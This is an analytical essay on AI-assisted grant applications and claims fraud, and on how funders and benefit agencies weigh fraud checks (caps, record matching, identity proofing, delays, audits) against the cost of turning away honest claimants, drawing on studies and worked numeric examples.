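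The Research on Research Institute found that 12 funders around the world received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but growth has been uneven. Applications for the ERC's mid-career grants fell slightly in the latest call, and those for its Advanced Grants grew by 3.9% in the past year, after growth of about 31% the year before. Researchers at every career stage have the same chatbots, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

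Success rates can also fall because funders make fewer awards. NIH's rate dropped from 18.5% in 2024 to 13.0% in 2025. If NIH had made as many awards as in 2024, the rate would have fallen only to 16.4%, so about three-fifths of the drop came from making fewer awards. By contrast, most of the fall in the success rate for ERC Starting Grants, from 8.8% to 4.8%, comes from extra applicants, although the ERC also expects to make 373 awards instead of 421.

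### AI writing and the other causes

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI writing, using confidential proposals from two large US universities, including unsuccessful ones. It compares the wording of 2021 abstracts with chatbot rewrites of them to estimate what share of the sentences in later abstracts AI had modified. That share was flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply. In 2023–2025 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with roughly 10–15%.

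At NIH, proposals with heavy AI use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than the same researcher's proposals with light use. The National Science Foundation showed no detectable difference. Comparing each researcher's own proposals controls for differences in talent, but researchers may use AI most to polish their strongest ideas, so AI didn't necessarily cause the difference at NIH.

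Qian and colleagues also found that AI-assisted proposals were more conventional, in that they were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Rewriting old abstracts with AI hardly changed this measure, which suggests that the ideas had become more similar and not just the prose. Still, NIH grants with more AI text led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though not to detectably more highly cited ones. There doesn't seem to have been a surge of empty proposals, at least among those that were funded.

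None of this shows that AI increased the number of applications, which Qian and colleagues didn't try to measure. Their confidential records might show whether researchers applied more often after taking up AI. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analyses the wording of 221,425 funded abstracts, but successful proposals alone can't show how many people applied.

The ERC's jump has at least one strong explanation besides AI. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports that the ERC used to accept Starting Grant applicants between two and seven years after their PhD and now accepts anyone up to ten years after it. That doubles the span of eligible years, so if people applied at the same rate throughout, the new rule alone would more than account for a 60% rise. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) adds national budget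 cuts and the funding troubles of US researchers, some of whom now apply to Europe. The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, thinks AI helps people write proposals faster, but the ERC can't tell how much of the new text AI wrote. It could count only the applicants who would have been eligible under the old rule to see how much growth the rule change doesn't explain.

Agence Europe's *EU research grants attract a record 17,058 applications from scientists worldwide* (2025) attributes the rise in Marie Curie fellowship applications to "Choose Europe", an EU campaign to attract scientists. The campaign's sponsors have an interest in that explanation, and nobody seems to have separated the campaign's effect from AI's.

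Scarce funding also leads researchers to submit more applications, even without AI. At NIH's 2023 success rate, a researcher who sent six average proposals had a 76% chance of winning at least one grant, assuming the outcomes were independent. At the 2025 rate the chance is 57%, and reaching about 75% takes ten proposals. Rejected proposals also add to the volume when researchers resubmit them. The anonymous US researcher DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, describes a "barrage" of well-scored proposals that NIH didn't fund in 2025 and that came back the next year.

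### NIH's limit of six

In July 2025 NIH announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, starting with the deadline of 25 September 2025. The limit covers new proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. In the formal notice, NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It didn't describe the evidence for AI's role, and elsewhere in the notice it wrote only that some of the applications "may have been generated with AI tools".

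NIH's policy bars applications that AI has "substantially" developed, but doesn't define "substantially". If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the researcher for a misconduct inquiry, refuse to cover costs or end the grant. Applicants must certify that the ideas are their own, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. A researcher who used AI to tidy a tenth of the sentences is probably safe, since NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows limited use to reduce paperwork.

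Only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six applications in 2024, so the six-application limit couldn't have cut the total much. If there were 50,000 applicants and the 650 above the limit averaged nine applications each, holding them to six would remove about 2,000, or 2% of the nearly 100,000 that NIH (2025) expected to review in the 2026 fiscal year. The limit was also looser in its first year, when applicants could send all six for deadlines spanning less than eight months.

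Applications have kept rising since the limit began. NIH reviewed a record 33,640 for its May 2026 round and already had more than 35,000 for January 2027 before the small business deadlines, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). NIH didn't attribute the growth to AI there. Some of it must come from disruption to NIH funding. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) documents fewer awards in 2025 and 2026 and longer waits for decisions. The limit may still have stopped the people who sent 40 applications, but we can't tell from the totals. NIH could settle that by publishing how many researchers reached the limit of six and how many applications it turned away.

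Meanwhile, honest applicants are getting less attention. NIH panels now discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half. Every application still gets written critiques from three reviewers, and NIH will consider the undiscussed middle third for funding.

### Where fraud comes in

There is little evidence that AI has increased grant fraud, as distinct from the number of grant applications. The application counts, the NIH notice and the study by Qian and colleagues don't identify any invented applicants or organisations, but none of them involved a search for such cases, so they don't show that there are none.

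Invented applicants would have difficulty getting large research grants, because the funder normally pays a university that employs the researcher and signs the application. A real researcher is more likely to submit false results. In 2019, Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle US government allegations that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal research grants. That case did not involve generative AI, which now makes it easier to produce a plausible graph of preliminary results. Reviewers rarely see the underlying data.

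Small grants and hardship funds look much more like settlements. Suppose a fund pays $300 within a few days to anyone who fills in a short form and uploads a bank statement. At $2.10 an application, the figure from the earlier example, a fraudster would break even if one in 140 succeeded. These funds are protected mainly by being small, since one that helps 200 families a year would notice 5,000 applications, although a dozen careful ones might go through. Funds that take applications only through a school or caseworker have the further protection of someone who has met the family.

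To win a $5,000 grant meant for community groups, a fraudster needs only one believable organisation with a bank account, and can reuse it with every local funder. As a safeguard, funders usually ask for a report after the event with photographs and receipts, but AI can supply those too. The counts above don't cover grants of either kind. The closest large-scale evidence comes from student aid and pandemic relief loans, where the fraud began before ChatGPT.

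### What the responses cost honest applicants

*Caps* don't affect most applicants, but they hurt people who depend on resubmitting. A researcher who resubmits three rejected proposals uses up half of NIH's allowance. Caps also can't stop growth from new applicants. The ERC allows one proposal per applicant under its 2027 programme, and Starting Grant applications still rose 60%. Caps work better against bulk filing, since a laboratory that wanted to send NIH 40 proposals would now need seven lead researchers willing to put their names on them.

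Short first stages save applicants the most work. If 1,000 people each spend 20 days on a full proposal for one of 50 grants, they spend 20,000 days in total. If everyone spends three days on an outline and only the best 150 write full proposals, the total is 6,000 days. Even if easier entry tripled the number of applicants, the total would be 12,000. However, an outline is the easiest part of an application for a chatbot to write, and reviewers would then have 3,000 of them to sort.

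CRANE used AI to reject half of the applications to a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After protests, CRANE agreed to reassess every application, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports. If CRANE publishes how many of the rejected proposals its reviewers would have funded, that figure will measure the AI's false rejections. UKRI plans to start by comparing AI's verdicts with past decisions, which puts no applicant at risk.

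UKRI also plans to have applicants review one another's proposals more often. A pilot cut the time to a decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The extra work may discourage thoughtless proposals, because anyone who submits one must then review several others. It would not have that effect if applicants had a chatbot write their reviews.

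*Interviews* test whether the applicant exists and understands the proposal. UKRI intends to use them for "higher-risk awards" but doesn't define the risk. Honest applicants have to travel or prepare for them, and those who speak haltingly or in a second language can be at a disadvantage. That burden seems fair for a $1.5 million grant, but for a hardship payment a short phone call is about the most a fund could reasonably ask.

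In a *lottery among qualified proposals*, reviewers pick out the strong proposals and the funder draws winners from that group. Research POP describes the idea, and funders in New Zealand and Switzerland have already used it for some grants. Lotteries change less than they seem to, because although excellent applicants can lose by chance, many already do. DrugMonkey reports that in 2025 NIH funded nearly all proposals only within the top 4%, and that many in the top 10% got nothing. A lottery could also help projects that panels tend to mark down. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) gives the example of research on news in a language with few speakers, which loses to English-language work because nobody has yet built the data. But a lottery used alone makes the problem of easily produced applications worse, because a near-copy submitted under a colleague's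 name gives another chance to win once it qualifies. The funder therefore also needs a cap on applications and a way to spot duplicates.

Paying by milestone doesn't reduce the number of applications, but it limits losses. A fake organisation that wins $100,000 in four equal instalments gets only the first $25,000 if the funder checks progress before paying again. A written progress report isn't enough evidence, because AI can write one, so somebody has to visit, call a partner or see the equipment. Honest groups without savings suffer most, because they may have to pay staff before the next instalment arrives. Larger first payments would help groups with a record of finished projects, but newcomers wouldn't qualify for them.

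The easiest check on a university or an established charity is to look up its registration number, which takes minutes. Requiring registration would shut out an unregistered parents' group that wants $500 for a playground, unless a registered charity can receive the money on its behalf. Fraudsters can also pass the check, because in many countries anyone can register a real company quickly and cheaply. A funder can learn more from how long the organisation has existed and whether the bank account is in its name.

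## Checks that go to the source, and their cost to honest claimants

A funder can do a small source check by looking up a charity's registration number. The answer comes from the register, so the applicant has no document to forge. Settlements and benefits can work the same way if someone holds a reliable record of the claimant. Other redesigns raise the cost of identities, payment accounts or waiting. In the $30 example, each dollar that a check adds to the cost of a false claim raises the break-even pass rate by 3.3 percentage points, but demanding a second receipt adds only about five cents to that cost.

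### Matching claims to records

A benefits agency can compare declared wages with employers' tax returns, an insurer can ask a hospital whether it treated the patient, and a settlement administrator can look for the claimant in a shop's loyalty-card data. A generated payslip is no use if it doesn't match the payroll record. The fraudster then needs the details of a real person who qualifies, or influence over whoever keeps the record.

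British welfare figures give a rough idea of how much good records reduce overpayment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates, from random samples of claims, that the department overpaid 0.2% of State Pension spending in the latest financial year and 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The pension depends mostly on age and past contributions, which the government already records. Universal Credit also depends on whether the claimant has a partner, savings or side earnings. Undeclared earnings, partners and savings made up over 60% of the money the department attributed to Universal Credit fraud, a category that includes suspected fraud. The earnings were mostly from self-employment, where no employer reports the wages. Pensions differ in other ways too, since age changes predictably, so a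 payroll check is unlikely to bring Universal Credit overpayments down to 0.2%.

Gaps in records hurt honest people. The department underpaid pensioners by £390 million in the same year, more than the £230 million it overpaid. Faulty contribution records were the largest cause of the underpayments, and most of that money was owed to people whose records omitted years they had spent caring for others.

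#### Child Benefit and the airline data

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has run the same source check with and without a safeguard. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and often keeps paying people who have moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used airline passenger data to find claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC investigated 4,183 of them. Staff first checked PAYE payroll tax records for a current UK job and cleared 527 people without contacting them. They suspended the other 3,656 claims and asked for proof of residence, and 2,245 claimants turned out to be ineligible.

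HMRC then expanded the scheme in August 2025. It dropped the payroll check because it had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them. It also searched five years of travel records instead of one. By October it had suspended 23,794 claims.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | Expanded scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
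| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC checked payroll records before suspending any claims in the pilot, but in the expanded scheme it checked them afterwards, once families had started to complain. As a result, it suspended 157 claims that it later accepted for every 100 it found ineligible. Some of the affected families in Northern Ireland had flown out but come home by land through Ireland, so the flight data showed no return. Most people probably received a 14-page letter with 73 questions and requests for documents such as bank statements and a doctor's letter.

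Keeping the payroll check would have spared 5,327 people, or 38% of those wrongly suspended. The longer search period probably accounts for some of the other 8,829. HMRC also began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so a few of those 8,829 may not have been eligible.

HMRC puts the savings at £60 million, about £6,300 for each ineligible claim it expects to confirm. Eligible families got their money back, so they mostly lost time, but nobody knows how much because HMRC couldn't tell auditors how long it took on average to reinstate payments. Since March 2026 it has restored the upfront payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and given people at least a month to reply before it suspends payments.

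#### False records

Thieves can also attack the record itself. A phishing scam against the PAYE system has cost HMRC £57 million (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). (The 17,000 in the title is more than the auditors later counted as eligible, perhaps because HMRC stopped some of the payments again.) A fraudster who registers a shell company can report wages for invented employees, dismiss them on paper and claim unemployment benefit for each one, and the state's wage records will support every claim. This takes months and some payroll tax, so it is much slower and more expensive than generating a payslip, but one false employer can support many claims. An insider can do the same more cheaply by adding a few entries to a real company's payroll.

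A source check also assumes that whoever holds the record is honest. In the Minnesota housing cases, the providers that kept the client notes were committing the fraud, so Medicaid would have learned more from the clients.

### Codes and payment accounts

The administrators of the Opperman and Evenflo settlements did a source check in advance by sending claim codes only to known class members. If each code works only once, a fraudster who wants to file 1,000 claims has to get into 1,000 mailboxes or steal the mailing file. Claims with codes appeared honest in both cases, which is the best field evidence for this design, but neither administrator reported testing whether those claims were true.

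Relatives can open a letter containing a claim code, and a thief who has taken over an email account can read a code sent there. More often, the address is out of date. Judge Lin's standing order in the Northern District of California requires any plan for email notice to cover updating addresses and trying again when messages bounce. Buyers who aren't on the contact list need another way to claim, and fraudsters will use it too, so codes do little to prevent fraud if that route has weak checks.

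Payment controls apply to everyone, listed or not. An administrator can cap the number of claims paid into each account and check with the bank that the account belongs to the named claimant. British banks already do this account-name matching for many ordinary transfers, and euro-area banks have had to do it since October 2025. Together, the two controls stop a fraudster from collecting 50 strangers' payments in one account. If an account in the right name costs $10 and can receive payment for only one claim, the cost of a false claim in the $30 example rises from $2.10 to $11.40, and the break-even pass rate rises from 7% to 38%.

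The $10 is a guess, and it is hard to find published figures on how much claims fraud name matching stops. Name matching doesn't stop a thief who has opened an account in the victim's name or taken over the victim's own account. It can also block a widow whose account is still in her husband's name, or someone who has no bank account and relies on a daughter's.

A bank account shared by several applicants should lead to a question instead of a refusal, because one person can own more than one company. Arizent's *An avalanche of fraud buried a small-business relief program* reports that when the Small Business Administration's inspector general flagged pandemic loans to applicants with the same bank account or address, the agency replied that many of the flagged loans were legitimate.

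### Proving that the claimant is the person on record

A thief with a full set of stolen details passes a lookup, so valuable claims also need identity proofing. In *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*, Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024) used 35 million debit card transactions to compare states that introduced identity proofing for unemployment insurance at different times. They grouped cards by how much unemployment money each received, how quickly and completely the holder withdrew it in cash, and whether wages arrived on the same card. Two of the five groups looked like identity theft.

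Between March 2020 and September 2021, thirty states hired firms to verify claimants, typically by photo or video. After a state did so, payments to the suspicious cards fell by 27% relative to other states, while payments to other cards didn't fall significantly. Khetan and colleagues estimate that the checks would have saved $9 billion nationwide if every state had used them from the start.

This is the strongest evidence that identity checks can cut fraud without hurting most honest people, but about three-quarters of the suspicious money still went out. That may be partly because some states checked only new claims, as GAO found. The 27% estimate could be too high if fraudsters moved to states without a check. An honest person without a savings account may withdraw the whole payment in cash on the first day. If the check shut that person out, the study would probably count it as prevented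 fraud.

NELP, which campaigns for workers, argues in *ID Verification* that identity verification systems rely, among other things, on claimants having good English. It adds that identity fraud was rare in regular unemployment insurance before the pandemic, yet most states applied the new checks to that program too.

#### Checks in person

An in-person check forces a fraudster to send someone to a particular place, where that person can be photographed or arrested. Such checks are hard to scale, both for criminals and for agencies. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began screening telephone claims and sending only the suspicious ones to an office. Nawrocki (2025) reports that it expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year. That is about one visit a week for each of some 1,230 field offices. Calling in every phone applicant would mean about 14 visits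 per office every working day.

India went much further, introducing stricter biometric identity requirements in its largest welfare programme, which sells subsidised food through local shops. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call the result "pain without gain" and don't think a short-lived attempt to reconcile the shops' records changes that. The two sides largely agree about the harm to beneficiaries and disagree mainly about whether the reforms brought any benefit. In later advice, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards against exclusion, including a way to collect benefits when the fingerprint system is offline.

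A fingerprint also proves only who came to the shop. It can't stop the shopkeeper from handing over less grain than the record shows.

#### Signed digital credentials

A mobile driving licence is a set of facts about a person that the licensing authority has signed with a cryptographic key. The phone holds a second key, which normally cannot be copied off the device. When a claims website asks for proof, the phone uses this key to sign a one-time value, and the website checks both the authority's signature and the phone's. A picture of a licence, however good, contains neither signature. The holder can also choose to share only some details, such as name and state of residence. The EU's digital identity wallet, which member states must offer by the end of 2026, applies the same method to other official documents, potentially including qualifications or proof of a bank account.

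To pass this check, a fraudster would have to steal an unlocked phone, trick its owner into approving a request, or persuade the licensing office to issue a credential in someone else's name. Bribing a clerk there would become more valuable, because one bad credential would work everywhere.

No field trial has yet shown how much claims fraud these credentials prevent. Adoption is also patchy. Unmitigated Risk's *How a $135 Billion Fraud Bootstrapped America's Digital Identity System*, a post on a personal blog, links states' adoption of mobile licences to their pandemic losses, but notes that Washington lost over $1 billion and still had no mobile licence programme. For years to come, a scheme that accepts mobile licences will also need a route for people without one.

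### Delays and payment in stages

Delay gives an agency time to notice that 300 claims arrived together. It also gives a victim of identity theft time to object, if someone writes to them about the claim.

In April 2025, Social Security began holding telephone claims for up to three business days while software checked them for fraud. *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (Evangelista, 2025), an internal memo to the head of the agency, reported that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process phone retirement claims on time by 25%. The check had found two claims with a high probability of fraud among more than 110,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). That is up to 165,000 business days of waiting for each suspicious claim. The software may have missed some fraud, but the agency already holds decades of earnings records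 for these claimants, so there may not have been much to find. The agency changed the policy within weeks.

Settlements take months to pay anyway, so an administrator could post a card to each claimant's address asking whether they had filed, without delaying honest claimants.

Payment in stages applies the same idea to larger sums. In *Emergency Money*, Morse describes how the Paycheck Protection Program, the larger of the pandemic loan schemes for businesses, paid first and decided later who could keep the money. That is sensible in an emergency and works when the borrower is a restaurant that still has premises and a bank account a year later, but it does nothing about a borrower who never existed.

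### Audits, and getting the money back

Random audits have the same weakness. The Department for Work and Pensions recovered about £1.2 billion last year, or 12% of the £9.9 billion it overpaid. The figure for Universal Credit was 9%. Some of the recovered money was probably overpaid in earlier years. Most of these debtors are real people, and many still receive benefits from which the department can deduct repayments. Khetan and colleagues argue that prosecution would be unlikely to recover much from organised identity thieves even if investigators could find them.

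Audits are better at measuring fraud, but only in the benefits they cover. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) samples five or six benefits a year and carries forward old rates for the others, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). If AI-made evidence spread in a benefit that hadn't been sampled recently, the published fraud rate for that benefit wouldn't change.

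Requiring documents can still deter fraud if an auditor could later compare them with a record. In January 2021 the Paycheck Protection Program began asking firms that wanted a second loan of more than $150,000 to prove, with tax filings, accounts or bank statements, that their receipts had fallen by at least a quarter. Smaller borrowers had to meet the same condition but didn't have to prove it upfront. Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, estimate that the rule cut overpayments by an average of $3,551 per firm across 209,482 firms, or $744 million in all. Many borrowers asked for $150,000 or slightly less to avoid the rule, and firms whose first loans had looked irregular were much more likely to do so.

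This happened before ChatGPT, and bank statements are easier to forge now. But the firms also seem to have feared giving the government a false document that somebody could compare with their tax return. AI doesn't remove that fear for a firm with a real name and address. The burden on honest borrowers was small because any business that pays tax has these papers, whereas not everyone who bought shampoo has proof of purchase.

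### Who gives up

Economists disagree about whom paperwork puts off. Some argue that hassle is useful, because people who badly need a small benefit will spend a morning applying for it and people with well-paid work won't. Others argue that forms stop people with the least education, health or time to think from claiming.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the effect of reducing hassle for claimants. They took about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were probably entitled to food assistance (SNAP, formerly food stamps) but weren't receiving it, and randomly divided them into three groups.

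| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Cost per extra person enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 6% | – |
| Letter saying they probably qualified | 11% | About $20 |
| Letter and help by phone with the application | 18% | About $60 |

Both letters brought in people who were less sick and had higher incomes than those who enrolled without one, which fits the theory that hassle keeps out the less needy. However, about 70% of the people who got letters never phoned, and they looked needier than those who did.

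Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing 118 Social Security field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who qualifies. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%. If all the lost awards belonged to people who never applied, about four in five of those put off would have qualified. The falls were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Queues at the remaining offices explained 54% of the drop in applications, and extra driving only 4%. A check that takes up staff time can therefore lengthen queues and put off honest claimants who aren't under suspicion.

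Deshpande and Li estimate that, under the current definition of disability, the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, but that they did more good than harm if only the most severely disabled deserve benefits. They also cite an experiment in Indonesia in which making households apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mainly screened out richer ones.

*Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) helps explain these conflicting results. Between 2009 and the mid-2010s, most US states suspended a rule that limits SNAP for childless adults who can't show 20 hours a week of work, training or volunteering. The study compared people aged 45 to 49, who were subject to the rule when it returned, with those aged 50 to 55, who weren't, in counties with and without it. The rule cut SNAP participation by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%, and didn't increase employment. The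 people who left had lower incomes than those who stayed.

Their explanation is that people who drop a benefit because the form is tiresome probably didn't value it much, so they lose little, while people who can't get the required document lose the whole benefit. The rule cost participants $1.27 for each dollar the government saved, counting only the trouble for those who stayed, and $2.19 when the losses of those who left were included.

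Anti-fraud checks are more like the work rule than an unsent letter, because some honest claimants can't pass them however hard they try. They may have no smartphone or credit history, or may have thrown away the receipt in 2019. The Pennsylvania results are more useful for deciding what to do about people who fail. Spending $60 to help someone get SNAP makes sense when the average benefit for older people is about $1,500 a year, but not when the payment is a $30 settlement. For a payment that small, sending a letter with a claim code is better, since it keeps out bots and probably brings in more honest claimants.

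### 100,000 claims under two designs

Suppose 100,000 people each start a $30 claim, and 20,000 of the claims are false. In one design, claimants submit a receipt and a detector checks it. In the other, the system searches the seller's records for the claimant, and anyone it can't find can appeal to a member of staff, who asks about the purchase. The detector's error rates come from the test of Hive in *SYNCRED-Bench*, described earlier, and everything else is assumed.

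| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people who still have a receipt | 70% | Assumed |
| Generated receipts the detector catches | 75.2% | Measured |
| Genuine receipts it rejects | 0.9% | Measured |
| Cost of each upload check | $0.50 | Assumed |
| Honest people in the seller's records | 75% | Assumed |
| False claims that match a record, using stolen details | 5% | Assumed |
| People not found who appeal | 50% of honest, 10% of false | Assumed |
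| Appeals that succeed | 80% of honest, 20% of false | Assumed |
| Cost of each lookup and each appeal | $1 and $10 | Assumed |

Paying every claim without checking provides a baseline.

| Result | No check | Upload and detector | Source check and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims paid | 20,000 | 4,960 | 1,380 |
| Honest people refused or put off | 0 | 24,500 | 12,000 |
| Honest people paid | 80,000 | 55,500 | 68,000 |
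| Cost of checking | $0 | $50,000 | $219,000 |
| Checking cost per valid claim paid | $0 | $0.90 | $3.22 |
| The same, plus false payments | $7.50 | $3.58 | $3.83 |

The two designs have nearly the same total cost per valid claim, but the source check pays 12,500 more honest people and about 3,600 fewer false claims. Almost everyone the upload design turns away had lost the receipt, so a better detector would hardly help them. If the payout were $300, false payments would dominate the total cost, which would be about $28 per valid claim for the upload design and $9 for the source check.

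The source check depends on the seller's records. If those records covered fewer than about 49% of honest buyers, the check would turn away more honest buyers than the upload design does. It would also lead to more appeals, each costing a third of the payout.

A false claim has a 25% chance of passing the upload check, so it brings in $7.44 on average and costs $2.10 to make. Fraudsters would presumably file many more. Under the source check the chance is 6.9%, just below the 7% needed to break even, and paying for stolen customer details would raise the fraudster's costs further. A year later, the upload check might face 60,000 false claims and the source check only a few thousand.

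### When a stricter check pays for itself

In this example, the source check costs $6.75 for each honest claim: $4.50 from a 15% chance of losing $30, $1 for the lookup and $1.25 for appeals. It saves about $26 on each false claim, so it is better than paying everybody if more than about 21% of claims are false. The upload design is better than paying everybody only above about 31%. At the 20% assumed in the tables, neither would pay for itself if a dollar kept from an honest person counts the same as a dollar paid to a thief.

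Supporters of stricter checks can point out that fraud rates in the worst settlements were far above these thresholds. Epiq thought that about 80% of the Juul claims were probably fraudulent. They can also say that a static comparison makes the unchecked system look better than it is, because it ignores that fraudsters who get paid come back with more claims. And in a settlement with a fixed fund, a wrongly refused buyer loses $30, but the class as a whole loses nothing.

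The case against the source check is strongest where fraud is rare. If 5% of the claims in the example were false, the check would stop about $140,000 of fraud but deny honest people about $430,000. The fraud rate in Social Security's phone claims seems to have been well below 5%. The money also matters more to people who receive benefits than to the average taxpayer. If a dollar wrongly withheld counts double, the source check is worth having only when at least about 30% of claims are false.

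Whether a source check is worthwhile for a given programme depends mostly on the share of false claims, the coverage of the records and how many honest people finish an appeal. An administrator can measure coverage before launch by taking a few hundred people who are certainly entitled, such as customers who complained to the company at the time, and counting how many the lookup finds. The test should include people with cash purchases, new surnames or several recent addresses, because they are the most likely to be missing from the records.

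To find out how many honest people give up, the administrator could invite 4,000 known buyers to claim and randomly assign half to each design. A difference of five percentage points in completed claims would then be unlikely to arise by chance. Random assignment matters because people who choose a receipt upload over an appeal probably differ from those who don't. The programme should also record how long each wrongly stopped person waited for payment, a figure HMRC didn't have.

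The share of false claims is harder to measure because it requires investigating randomly chosen claims, as suggested earlier for insurers. Repeating this after the new check starts would show whether fraudsters had left or adapted. These tests cannot determine how much worse it is to refuse an honest claimant than to pay a fraudulent one. Whoever approves the check has to make that judgment, and should publish it with the results.
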